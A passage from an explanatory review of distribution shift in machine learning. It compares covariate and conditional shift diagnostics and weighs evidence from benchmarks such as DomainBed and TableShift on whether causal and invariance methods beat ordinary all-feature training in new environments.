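R_T − R_S = (E_shared[r_S] − R_S) + E_shared[r_T − r_S] + (R_T − E_shared[r_T])

The first term is the loss from familiar but hard inputs that have become more common. The second is the loss from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and the third is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

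Suppose 80 percent of a hospital's scans are clear and 20 percent are blurred, and a classifier misreads 5 percent of the clear scans and 25 percent of the blurred ones. At a new hospital, 40 percent of scans are clear, 40 percent are blurred and 20 percent come from an unfamiliar camera, with error rates of 8, 28 and 40 percent respectively. The shared distribution is two thirds clear and one third blurred. The overall error rate rises from 9 to 22.4 percent, and the three terms split this 13.4-point increase into 2.7, 3.0 and 7.7 points. The method attributes the last term to a shift in P(X), although the relation between scan and disease may also differ for the new camera's images. It can therefore understate conditional shift when the environments overlap little.

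Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each source case by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its estimated probability of coming from the source. These weights cannot exceed 1, whereas importance weights can be very large. The method needs labelled target cases, but fewer than training a new model would.

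They tested it on American census data, predicting whether people have a job. In each case they knew what had caused the shift.

| Change from source to target | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or absent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 points | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

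Each pattern suggested a different remedy. Recording education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 percent without any training data from Maryland. In the second case, the data included nobody over 25 to reweight, but adding data on older people raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. In the third, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

Other methods give more detailed diagnoses. *Why did the Model Fail?* attributes the change in performance to specific factors, such as the distribution of one input. A factor's share can depend on the order in which an analyst changes the factors, so the paper uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all orders. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for the subgroups in which performance fell most, since an average can hide them.

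*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* defines covariate and conditional shift without requiring overlap, so both are well defined even if no input occurs in both environments. It pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs to keep the total distance small. It then measures covariate shift by this total distance and conditional shift by the average difference between the outcome distributions within pairs. But the measure of conditional shift can be positive even when P(Y|X) has not changed. For example, if the pairing matches a day at 18 °C in the warm region with a day at 8 °C in the cold one, their electricity demands differ by 30 units, although demand at each temperature is the same in both regions.

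### Tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied Cai and colleagues' method to five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey and concern income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another. The table gives the seven cases they selected to represent a range of shifts, with boosted decision trees as the model.

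| Outcome | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
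| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last case artificially by changing the age mix within one state, because they found hardly any natural shifts driven mainly by changes in P(X). In 87 percent of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half the loss (their introduction gives 80 percent). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that shifts in P(Y|X) are the most common.

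These percentages describe only large drops in accuracy, so they exclude conditional shifts that leave the model's accuracy unchanged and mild covariate shifts that the model handles well. The original datasets also come only from economics and transport. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* includes health care and education.

Older benchmarks, which researchers use to compare a model's performance across demographic groups, contained much milder changes. To measure the shift between groups in five such datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They compared its error on the smallest group with the lowest error a model of the same type could achieve there. If these errors are 24 and 20 percent, the relative regret is 24/20 − 1, or 20 percent. The relative regret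 was small on all five datasets, so the relation learned from one group largely carried over to the other. Good results on these datasets were therefore obtained under little conditional shift.

The type of shift also affected how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and fitted a straight line to the two accuracies. Source accuracy explained 75 and 84 percent of the variation in target accuracy in the last two cases in the table, but only 4 to 51 percent in the other five. Under a strong conditional shift, held-out source accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for the target.

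Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most conditional shifts in tabular data. They identified the people whose predicted incomes differed most between a model fitted to California and one fitted to Puerto Rico. These were mainly college graduates in fields such as management, finance and education, where income may depend on speaking English. The census had asked about English proficiency, but the standard dataset left it out. Adding English proficiency reduced the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 to 2.1 points. It made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a variable that stabilizes the relation for one target may not do so for another.

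### Replication studies

Experiments repeated at many sites provide another kind of evidence, because each site measures the same effect and records its participants' characteristics. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyses 680 studies at 65 sites from two large replication projects. It uses data from one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for differences in recorded characteristics. If covariate shift were the only difference, the adjusted prediction intervals would contain the new result at the stated rate. The intervals contained it less often than that, so the relation between recorded and unrecorded variables also differed between sites.

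Even a modest conditional shift has a large effect on such intervals. A 95 percent interval that allows only for sampling error contains the result 83 percent of the time if the relation also varies between sites with a standard deviation equal to that of the sampling error. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the figure is 62 percent. Recruiting more participants lowers the percentage further, because the interval shrinks while the shift stays the same.

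Jin and colleagues also found that the measurable covariate shift helps to predict the conditional shift, which an analyst cannot measure. The pattern appeared only when they standardized both shifts, expressing each relative to the ordinary variation in the data. On this scale, the covariate shift was often an upper bound on the conditional shift.

Suppose, as an invented example, that recorded characteristics predict a part of the outcome with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the unpredictable remainder has a standard deviation of 3 points. If a new site differs by 0.2 standard deviations in the predictable part, adjusting for that difference changes the estimate by only 0.1 points. If the remainder shifts by up to 0.2 of its standard deviation, the result can differ by up to another 0.6 points. Reweighting removes a small part of the difference between the sites, but the measured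 shift still indicates how wide the interval should be. Intervals that Jin and colleagues built on this principle were reliable without being needlessly wide.

They explain the pattern with a model in which environments differ through random changes to the whole distribution. Under such changes, the average of any variable, recorded or not, tends to shift in proportion to its standard deviation, so shifts in the recorded variables indicate the typical size of shifts in the unrecorded ones. This reasoning fails when a change targets one mechanism. For example, if a state changes its public insurance rules, P(Y|X) can change sharply while the residents stay the same. Sites that repeat a common experiment probably differ in more diffuse ways than hospitals with different equipment or lenders with different approval policies.

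### Shifts in hidden confounders

Models that use every available input often do at least as well in new environments as models designed for invariance. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) traces this to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables U that affect both X and Y. When the distribution of U changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once. Only P(X, Y|U) stays the same, and estimating it requires observing U.

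They measure shifts by mutual information, which is zero if two variables are independent and grows with how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For inputs X, outcome Y and environment E, I(X; E) measures covariate shift and I(Y; E|X) measures conditional shift. In the earlier example, regions A and B differ only in how many people smoke. If the regions are mixed equally and only coughs are recorded, the covariate shift is 0.003 bits and the conditional shift is 0.011 bits. If smoking is recorded as well, the covariate shift rises to 0.278 bits and the conditional shift falls to 0. The inputs then differ much more between the regions, but their relation to the disease is the same in both.

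Reddy and colleagues' argument concerns how much a model's features φ reveal about the outcome. The chain rule for mutual information gives a simple version:

I(φ; Y) = I(φ; Y|E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E|Y)

The last term measures how much the features vary between environments among cases with the same outcome. Reducing it helps if the other terms stay the same, which is the argument for invariance. But removing everything related to the environment also reduces the second term and may reduce the first, which measures how well the features predict within each environment. Reddy and colleagues prove that generalizing well under a hidden confounding shift requires learning relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones.

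Their example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Y rises with X within each environment, but the slope is negative in a regression on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimization, V-REx and group DRO produced similar errors. Adding summaries of X in each environment, such as its mean and standard deviation, recovered the right direction, and adding a proxy for U improved predictions further.

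The following equations, with invented numbers, produce the same reversal:

X := U + noise
Y := X − 2U + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1, and U is 0, 5 and 10 in three equally sized training environments. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but the pooled regression gives −0.89. X averages 15 in two new environments. In the first, U has risen to 15. In the second, U is 5 and something else has raised X by 10.

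| Prediction rule | Squared error, U = 15 | Squared error, U = 5 and X raised |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression on X | 5.8 | 361 |
| Causal coefficient, X − 10 | 401 | 1 |
| X and its average in the environment | 1 | 401 |

If the confounder shifts, the pooled regression does far better than the causal coefficient, even though its slope has the wrong sign. If X shifts for another reason, the causal coefficient is best. The distribution of X is the same in both environments, so we cannot distinguish them using unlabelled data. Whether the argument explains the success of all-feature models therefore depends on how often real shifts resemble a shift in the confounder.

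In experiments on tabular benchmarks and synthetic data, Reddy and colleagues find evidence that hidden confounding is common. Models that learned more environment-specific relations tended to be more accurate in both old and new environments, and generalization improved when models used informative inputs that don't cause the outcome. These results fit their explanation but don't rule out others, because a positive I(Y; E|X) can also come from a change in the outcome's mechanism or from selection on unrecorded variables. For example, one of their tasks is predicting which households receive food stamps, and eligibility rules differ between states. These rules can change P(Y|X) without affecting the households' attributes, in which case they are not confounders.

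### Images and text

Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shifts to be rarer in images and text, because pixels and words usually contain most of what determines the label. Zeng and colleagues say that covariate shift predominates in computer vision because people label different images consistently. Neither study tested this. The idea is plausible when annotators see only the image and apply the same rules everywhere, but much less so when the label comes from a source other than the image, as in medicine. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray data, one hospital system's images counted as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

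Cai and colleagues give some direct evidence from satellite images labelled by land use. They trained two networks on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 and later, which had a different mix of regions. One network was trained normally, and the other was trained adversarially to make its features similar in both periods. They split each network's drop in performance using its features instead of the raw pixels.

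| Source of the lost accuracy | Ordinary network | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder features | 2.8 points | 0.3 |
| Changed relation between features and label | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or absent features | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The ordinary network's result supports the claim, since the change in the distribution of its features explains the whole drop. The adversarial network faced the same images and labels, but most of its drop came from a change in the relation between its features and land use. Matching the features had removed information that kept this relation stable, so a covariate shift in the images became a conditional shift in the features. Consistent labels guarantee at most that P(Y|image) is stable, so the relation between land use and the features a network extracts can still change.

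Even where P(Y|image) is stable, reweighting may not help. A cow photographed on a beach is still labeled "cow", but if the training set has no beach pictures, there are no such examples to upweight. For images, the claim that labels stay consistent is therefore a better argument for broad training data than for importance weights.

### Identifying the shift in one application

General findings like those of Liu and colleagues can suggest what to expect, but a developer needs outcomes from the target population to find out which shift has occurred. These outcomes should come from a random sample of target cases. If a bank uses only the loans it approved, a difference in approval policies can look like a change in how borrowers behave.

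The sample must also be large enough. If the model's error rate is about 20 percent, 32 random outcomes estimate it with a standard error of 7 percentage points. That may be enough to choose between two very different predictors, but not to explain a 5-point drop. About 700 outcomes reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. Splitting the drop requires more outcomes because the weights lower the effective sample size.

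If the relation has changed, the developer's next step is to record suspected missing variables for cases in both environments and repeat the comparison. In the Maryland and Puerto Rico examples, one extra variable removed most of the loss. If the relation still differs after the developer adds plausible variables, the outcome's mechanism may have changed, and the developer probably needs enough target outcomes to refit the model. Liu and colleagues improved accuracy more by adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from the group whose incomes had diverged most than by adding 250 chosen at random.

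Outcomes from several past environments are useful before the model moves to a new one. For example, a hospital group can treat each of its hospitals in turn as the target and measure how much of the loss in performance comes from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. These measurements can guide the choice of method for the next hospital if it differs from the existing hospitals in the same ways that they differ from one another.

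## Whether causal and invariance methods predict better in new environments

When researchers have outcomes from several environments, they can also compare the methods directly by training each one on some environments and testing it on one they left out. In most of these comparisons, ERM with every available input has matched or beaten methods designed for invariance. The best-documented exception comes from intensive care, where a mild causal penalty reduced prediction errors by a few percent.

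### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for predicting in new environments, but the results were hard to compare because the researchers had used different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which runs nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are styles, such as photographs and sketches. In VLCS, they are four collections of photographs, and in Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals, they are camera locations.

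Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each environment in turn as the test environment. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

ERM averaged 67.0 percent accuracy in the test environments. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, averaged 67.2 percent. IRM averaged 66.0 percent and group DRO averaged 65.5. Almost all of IRM's deficit relative to ERM came from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7 percent and ERM scored 41.2. Over the other six datasets, the two were within 0.2 points of each other.

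This version of ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 percent on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Some earlier methods therefore looked good partly because their inventors compared them with a weak version of ERM.

### How the choice of settings decides the contest

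A developer has to choose IRM's penalty strength, λ, and similar settings in most other methods without outcomes from the new environment. DomainBed compares three rules for choosing these settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
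| Each training environment, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Cases from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures average over all three environments, so they differ from the earlier figures, which covered only the reversed-colour environment. IRM beat ERM by 12 points when the settings were chosen using test data, but lost by a fraction of a point when they were chosen using held-out data from the training environments. Colour predicts the label in that held-out data just as it does in the data used for training, so choosing settings this way favours a penalty too weak to stop the model from using colour.

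Leaving out whole environments doesn't solve this problem on Colored MNIST, which has only two training environments. With one left out, IRM has no second environment to compare with the first.

Even when settings were chosen using test data, IRM's advantage over ERM came from Colored MNIST alone. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0 percent accuracy and ERM 70.7 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in those six, the relationship between image and label probably doesn't depend on the environment, as it does in Colored MNIST. If so, the shifts are covariate shifts, for which theory already favours a flexible model trained on all the training data. They conclude that a method is incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings, because any rule for choosing them relies on an assumption about the new environment that can't be tested with training data.

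Knowledge of the test data can also influence a comparison of methods indirectly, for example if researchers narrow the range of settings after seeing earlier results. To measure how much such knowledge can raise accuracy, Yu and colleagues chose settings by test accuracy on three environments of NICO++, a dataset of objects against various backgrounds. This added 1.26 points if each environment had its own settings, and 0.72 points if all three shared the same settings. Many of the differences between methods on DomainBed are no larger than that.

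### DomainBed results since 2020

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and outperformed all the recent methods it was compared with on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on four of the DomainBed datasets. With ResNet-50, the network DomainBed had used, ERM averaged 59.8 percent accuracy and IRM 52.2. SAGM, a newer method that looks for solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, averaged 61.9. ERM also averaged 61.9 percent with a small vision transformer, although its accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 47.2 to 42.0.

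Causal methods can do better under restricted conditions. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze a pretrained network so that any difference between methods would come from their objectives. Its method gained an average of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. But ERM scored 62.2 percent on PACS in this setting, compared with 85.7 percent in DomainBed, where the whole network was trained. A developer who can retrain the network would gain far more from that than from changing the objective.

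Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the comparison to combinations of video, sound, text and vibration signals. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose all settings using held-out training data.

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound and motion) | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
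| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which describes the results for sentiment better than those for motor faults. However, the table overstates the advantage of the specialized methods because the best one for each task was chosen after the results were known. MBCD, the best method for kitchen actions from video and sound, came last for motor faults, behind ERM. A developer with a new task could not have known which method to pick. For motor faults, even the best method remained more than 20 points below a model trained on the target environment.

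### Tabular data

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* makes a similar comparison on tabular data, testing 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with 100 combinations of settings per method. It includes only tasks on which well-tuned boosted trees lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy in the new environment. The losses ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 for predicting students' answers in new schools.

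No method consistently beat boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller shift gaps, but mainly because they were less accurate in the training environments. A small shift gap is therefore a poor goal in itself. A model that falls from 85 to 80 percent accuracy has a larger gap than one that falls from 81 to 79, but it is still more accurate in the new environment.

Across tasks and methods, models that were more accurate in the training environments also tended to be more accurate in new ones (correlation 0.81), partly because some tasks are easier in every environment. The shift gap also grew with the change in the outcome's frequency (correlation about 0.7), but was not clearly related to the measured change in P(Y|X). This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that conditional shifts cause most large drops, but the correlation with outcome frequency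 doesn't identify the cause, because that frequency can change when either P(X) or P(Y|X) changes. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy in both training and new environments.

### Causal features against all features

These comparisons mostly tested algorithms that search for invariance, so a causal method could have lost because the search failed. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided the search by choosing the causes by hand, using published research. They studied 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, and sorted each task's features into overlapping groups. The causal group contained features that almost certainly affect the outcome, and for which it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. The "arguably causal" group added features that might affect the outcome, or that both affect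 it and are affected by it. In tasks where some features were clearly effects of the outcome, those features formed an anticausal group.

The diabetes task has 25 features, and its environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt classed four features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group has 17 features, including these four. It adds obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking, because these affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. Six features are anticausal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely.

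The main comparison included 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the training and the new environments. Models that also included arguably causal features, but not the rest, came next. In seven tasks, models that used only the clear causes mostly predicted the same outcome for everyone.

The shift gap, or loss of accuracy, was also significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where they again predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The next table gives approximate ranges for three tasks, read from Nastl and Hardt's plots.

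| Task | New environment | Features (all / arguably causal / causal) | Accuracy there | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Another region | 23 / 15 / 4 | 60–80% | up to about 8 points |
| Diabetes | Other racial groups | 25 / 17 / 4 | 82.5–83.5% | 4–5 points |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 / 21 / 11 | 95–96% | 1–2 points |

For income, the choice of features made a large difference. For diabetes and unemployment, all the models were within about one point of each other, including one that predicts the same outcome for everyone. Most people are neither diabetic nor unemployed, so a constant prediction is hard to improve on. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, and their conclusions held.

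Adding effects of the outcome to the causal or arguably causal features also raised accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. Used alone, these effects predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods, which look for invariance, never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where they could run. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. Two other algorithms for finding causes identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt's sources treat it as an effect of diabetes.

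### Defences of causal prediction

The minimax theorem requires the data to include all the parents of the outcome, and these datasets probably don't. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status are clearly not all the causes of diabetes. When a parent is missing, other features can partly replace it, as in Zuo and Wang's example. Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of models that use all features to hidden confounding. Kostin and colleagues add that researchers usually cannot identify the invariant features from the training environments, and that even if they could, those features might predict the target only weakly.

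On this defence, the theorem still holds, but if ordinary records of health, work and education rarely contain all the causes, its guarantee rarely applies to them. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they conclude that its advocates now have to produce real datasets on which their methods succeed.

The second defence is that the shifts were too mild. The theorem's guarantee covers arbitrarily large changes in the other features, and in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features predict better only after a strong shift. They also point out that if environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier in one can be the best in all. This holds exactly if the frequencies of inputs change but P(Y|X) does not.

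The best yes-or-no prediction can stay the same even when P(Y|X) changes. Suppose the risk of diabetes for a certain kind of patient rises from 10 to 30 percent. "No diabetes" is still the best prediction. A comparison based on accuracy can therefore miss a large conditional shift that would matter to a hospital that uses the predicted risks.

Accuracy fell sharply on some TableShift tasks, so the shifts were not mild in every sense. Causal prediction guards against shifts that make the effects of the outcome misleading, but accuracy can also fall for other reasons. Predicting whether students answer questions correctly was the only task in which dropping a feature clearly helped in the new environment. That feature was the skill a question tests, such as rounding, which plainly affects whether a student answers correctly. The mix of skills differed strongly between schools. Dropping the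 feature plausibly helped because the new schools taught skills that were rare in the training data, and models that used the feature had to extrapolate.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their sorting of features is also uncertain, so they removed single features from the causal group, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Except in the task of predicting students' answers, none of these changes predicted better than using all the features. Twenty-five features have about 33 million subsets, so 500 draws would almost certainly miss the exact set of parents. But if each feature has an even chance of being left out, about 250 of the draws omit any given one, so a single badly misleading feature would probably have shown up, as the tested skill did.

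Nastl and Hardt suggest that differences in causal relations between places also help explain their results. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If the mechanism that produces the outcome differs between places, a complete and correct list of causes does not guarantee a stable prediction.

### Anchor regression in intensive care

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, report the strongest positive result on field data. They combined nine databases covering 400,000 intensive-care patients in America, Europe and China. Some relations in these data, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure, should be stable, while others depend on hospital policy. For example, doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to the sickest patients, so receiving them predicts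 death, but how strongly depends on when each hospital uses them.

Anchor regression keeps all the features and adds a penalty on each database's average error, with the strength set by γ. Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which applies the penalty to boosted trees. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. In anchor boosting, each new tree is fitted to

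(y − f(x)) + (γ − 1) · (average error in the patient's database)

With γ = 4, if a patient's outcome is 0.3 above the prediction and outcomes in that patient's database average 0.1 above their predictions, the patient's error is counted as 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. The new tree therefore gives more weight to removing errors that a whole database shares. The worst-case guarantee for linear anchor regression does not apply to trees.

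Six databases served as the core. Londschien and colleagues tested on each of these after training on the other five. They set aside three more as especially unlike the core and tested on them after training on all six. The table shows how much the penalty reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, one day ahead. (The prediction is of its logarithm.)

| Target database | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
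|---|---|---|
| eICU (207 American hospitals) | about 1% | small |
| MIMIC-III (Boston, 2001–2008) | about 1% | small |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | about 1% | none noted |
| SICdb (Salzburg) | none noted | 1–3% |
| AUMCdb (Amsterdam), MIMIC-IV (Boston) | none noted | none noted |
| NWICU (Chicago)* | about 1% | none noted |
| Zigong (Chinese patients with infections)* | none noted | 1–3% |
| PICdb (Chinese children's hospital)* | about 3% | 1–3% |

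\* Set aside as especially unlike the core databases.

Anchor boosting improved predictions of acute kidney injury within 48 hours by about 1 percent at some targets and 4 percent at the children's hospital, measured by a score that rewards finding rare events with few false alarms.

To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues asked how many of its own patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. The penalty roughly doubled this number in the best cases, which included anchor boosting on MIMIC-III and linear anchor regression on eICU. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but data from fewer than 100 of its own patients were enough to train a model that matched the improved one.

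The penalty can achieve these gains with a good γ, but a good γ is difficult to choose. Selecting it by leaving out each core database in turn usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three unusual databases. The best γ for linear models also depended on the ordinary penalty on large coefficients, falling by a factor of about ten when that penalty was ten times as strong.

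It is also unclear how much the gains depend on causal reasoning. The penalty still helped when Londschien and colleagues used diagnosis codes instead of the database as the anchor, although the codes are not valid anchors in theory because doctors usually assign them at the end of a stay. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It may equally mean that the penalty works for a different reason than the theory gives.

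### How much local data replaces the outside model

The study also measured when outside data stop being useful, and identified three regimes:

1. With very few local patients, a hospital does best to use the outside model unchanged.
2. With more, it should refit that model. For boosted trees, this means keeping the questions each tree asks and moving its answers part of the way towards the values that fit local patients.
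3. With many local patients, it should train a new model on its own data and ignore the rest.

For five of the core databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and added nothing once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting the blood markers creatinine or lactate. A typical adult unit with 1,000 past patients would therefore benefit from an outside model, while a children's unit of the same size would gain little from one.

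A separate model by Manuel Burger and colleagues relied on scale instead of a causal penalty. According to Londschien and colleagues, it also predicted about as well at a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand of that hospital's own patients. Data from other hospitals may therefore be valuable with or without the penalty.

### Why the results differ

The intensive-care study conflicts less with the others than it appears to. Nastl and Hardt tested discarding every feature that is not a cause and found that this lowered accuracy. Londschien and colleagues did not discard any features for causal reasons. Their penalty only reduces reliance on relations that vary between databases, and with γ between 1 and 4 the result stays fairly close to that of ordinary training. Both studies support using informative features whether or not they are causes.

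The studies also differ in how small an improvement they could detect. A 1 percent improvement in squared error is detectable with a continuous outcome and hundreds of thousands of patients, but it might change hardly any yes-or-no predictions. Nastl and Hardt did not test anchor regression, so their results don't rule out gains of this size on their tasks.

A third factor on DomainBed is that most of its shifts probably leave the relation between image and label unchanged. Researchers also dispute whether such datasets can reveal harmful shortcuts at all. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the success of pooled ERM as a persistent puzzle, and its theory favours models that use information about the environment to adapt their predictions. The doubling and refitting results from intensive care are compatible with that view, because a modest amount of local data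 often helped more than the penalty.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The main explanations for the success of all-feature models make different predictions, so an experiment could distinguish between them. It would need a system in which researchers can record every cause of the outcome and change each mechanism separately, such as the light tunnel that Goddard and Xiang used. They would then independently vary how many of the causes the models receive as inputs and how strongly the mechanisms that produce the outcome's effects change.

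If non-causal features help because they replace missing parents, their advantage should disappear once the models include all the parents. In Zuo and Wang's example, the proxy X adds nothing once the missing cause C₁ is recorded.

If the features help because they are reliable effects of the outcome, recording more causes will not remove their advantage, but a large enough shift will. The effect X₂ in the earlier three-variable example behaves this way. Finally, if the outcome's mechanism varies, the causal model will lose accuracy even when it includes every cause and nothing else changes.

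Researchers should tune each method without outcomes from the test environment. They should then repeat the comparison, tuning with those outcomes, to measure how much poor tuning reduces accuracy. They should also score predicted probabilities or continuous outcomes, because yes-or-no accuracy can miss a change in P(Y|X).

Existing data allow partial versions of this experiment. Liu and colleagues' census data include English proficiency, and adding that variable removed most of the loss in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico. Researchers could compare causal and all-feature models with and without it. Nastl and Hardt describe a strong shift in measurement at a Boston hospital that replaced its records system in 2008. Models trained on the hospital's raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, while models trained on clinical concepts, which group different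 measurements of the same bodily quantity, lost little accuracy. If those concepts reflect causes, this is some evidence for causal modelling, but comparing causal and all-feature models before and after the change would test it directly.

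## Whether the benchmarks can reveal harm from spurious associations

ERM's success in these comparisons has two possible explanations. Relying on spurious associations may do little harm in practice, or the associations may still hold in the test environments, so that models lose nothing by using them. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations by comparing many models on the same two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a new environment.

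### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for a wide range of models and shifts. They used variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and a synthetic pose-estimation task. When out-of-distribution accuracy is plotted against in-distribution accuracy, the models for a given task lie close to a rising straight line.

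The graph uses a transformed scale. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns an accuracy of 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2, which stretches the scale near 100 percent. Accuracy is "on the line" if there is a positive number a and a small ε such that every model f satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(acc_in(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_out(f))| ≤ ε

where each transformed accuracy is the difference from its average over all the models. The Pearson correlation measures the fit. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line.

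A developer can use this pattern to choose a model for a new environment by its accuracy in the old one. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note that the pattern does not show how accurate the model will be there, and that measuring this normally requires labelled cases. They found that where accuracy follows this pattern, the rate at which two networks agree follows a similar one, and an analyst can measure agreement without labels.

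Many researchers also took the line as evidence that spurious associations rarely matter. If some models relied on them more than others, those models should do better on the first test and worse on the second, which would weaken the linear trend or make it slope downwards.

Models can stay on the line while losing a lot of accuracy, as long as they all lose it in a regular way. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the loss on shifted image sets to a larger share of confusing images, on which networks make more errors.

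### When a test can expose a shortcut

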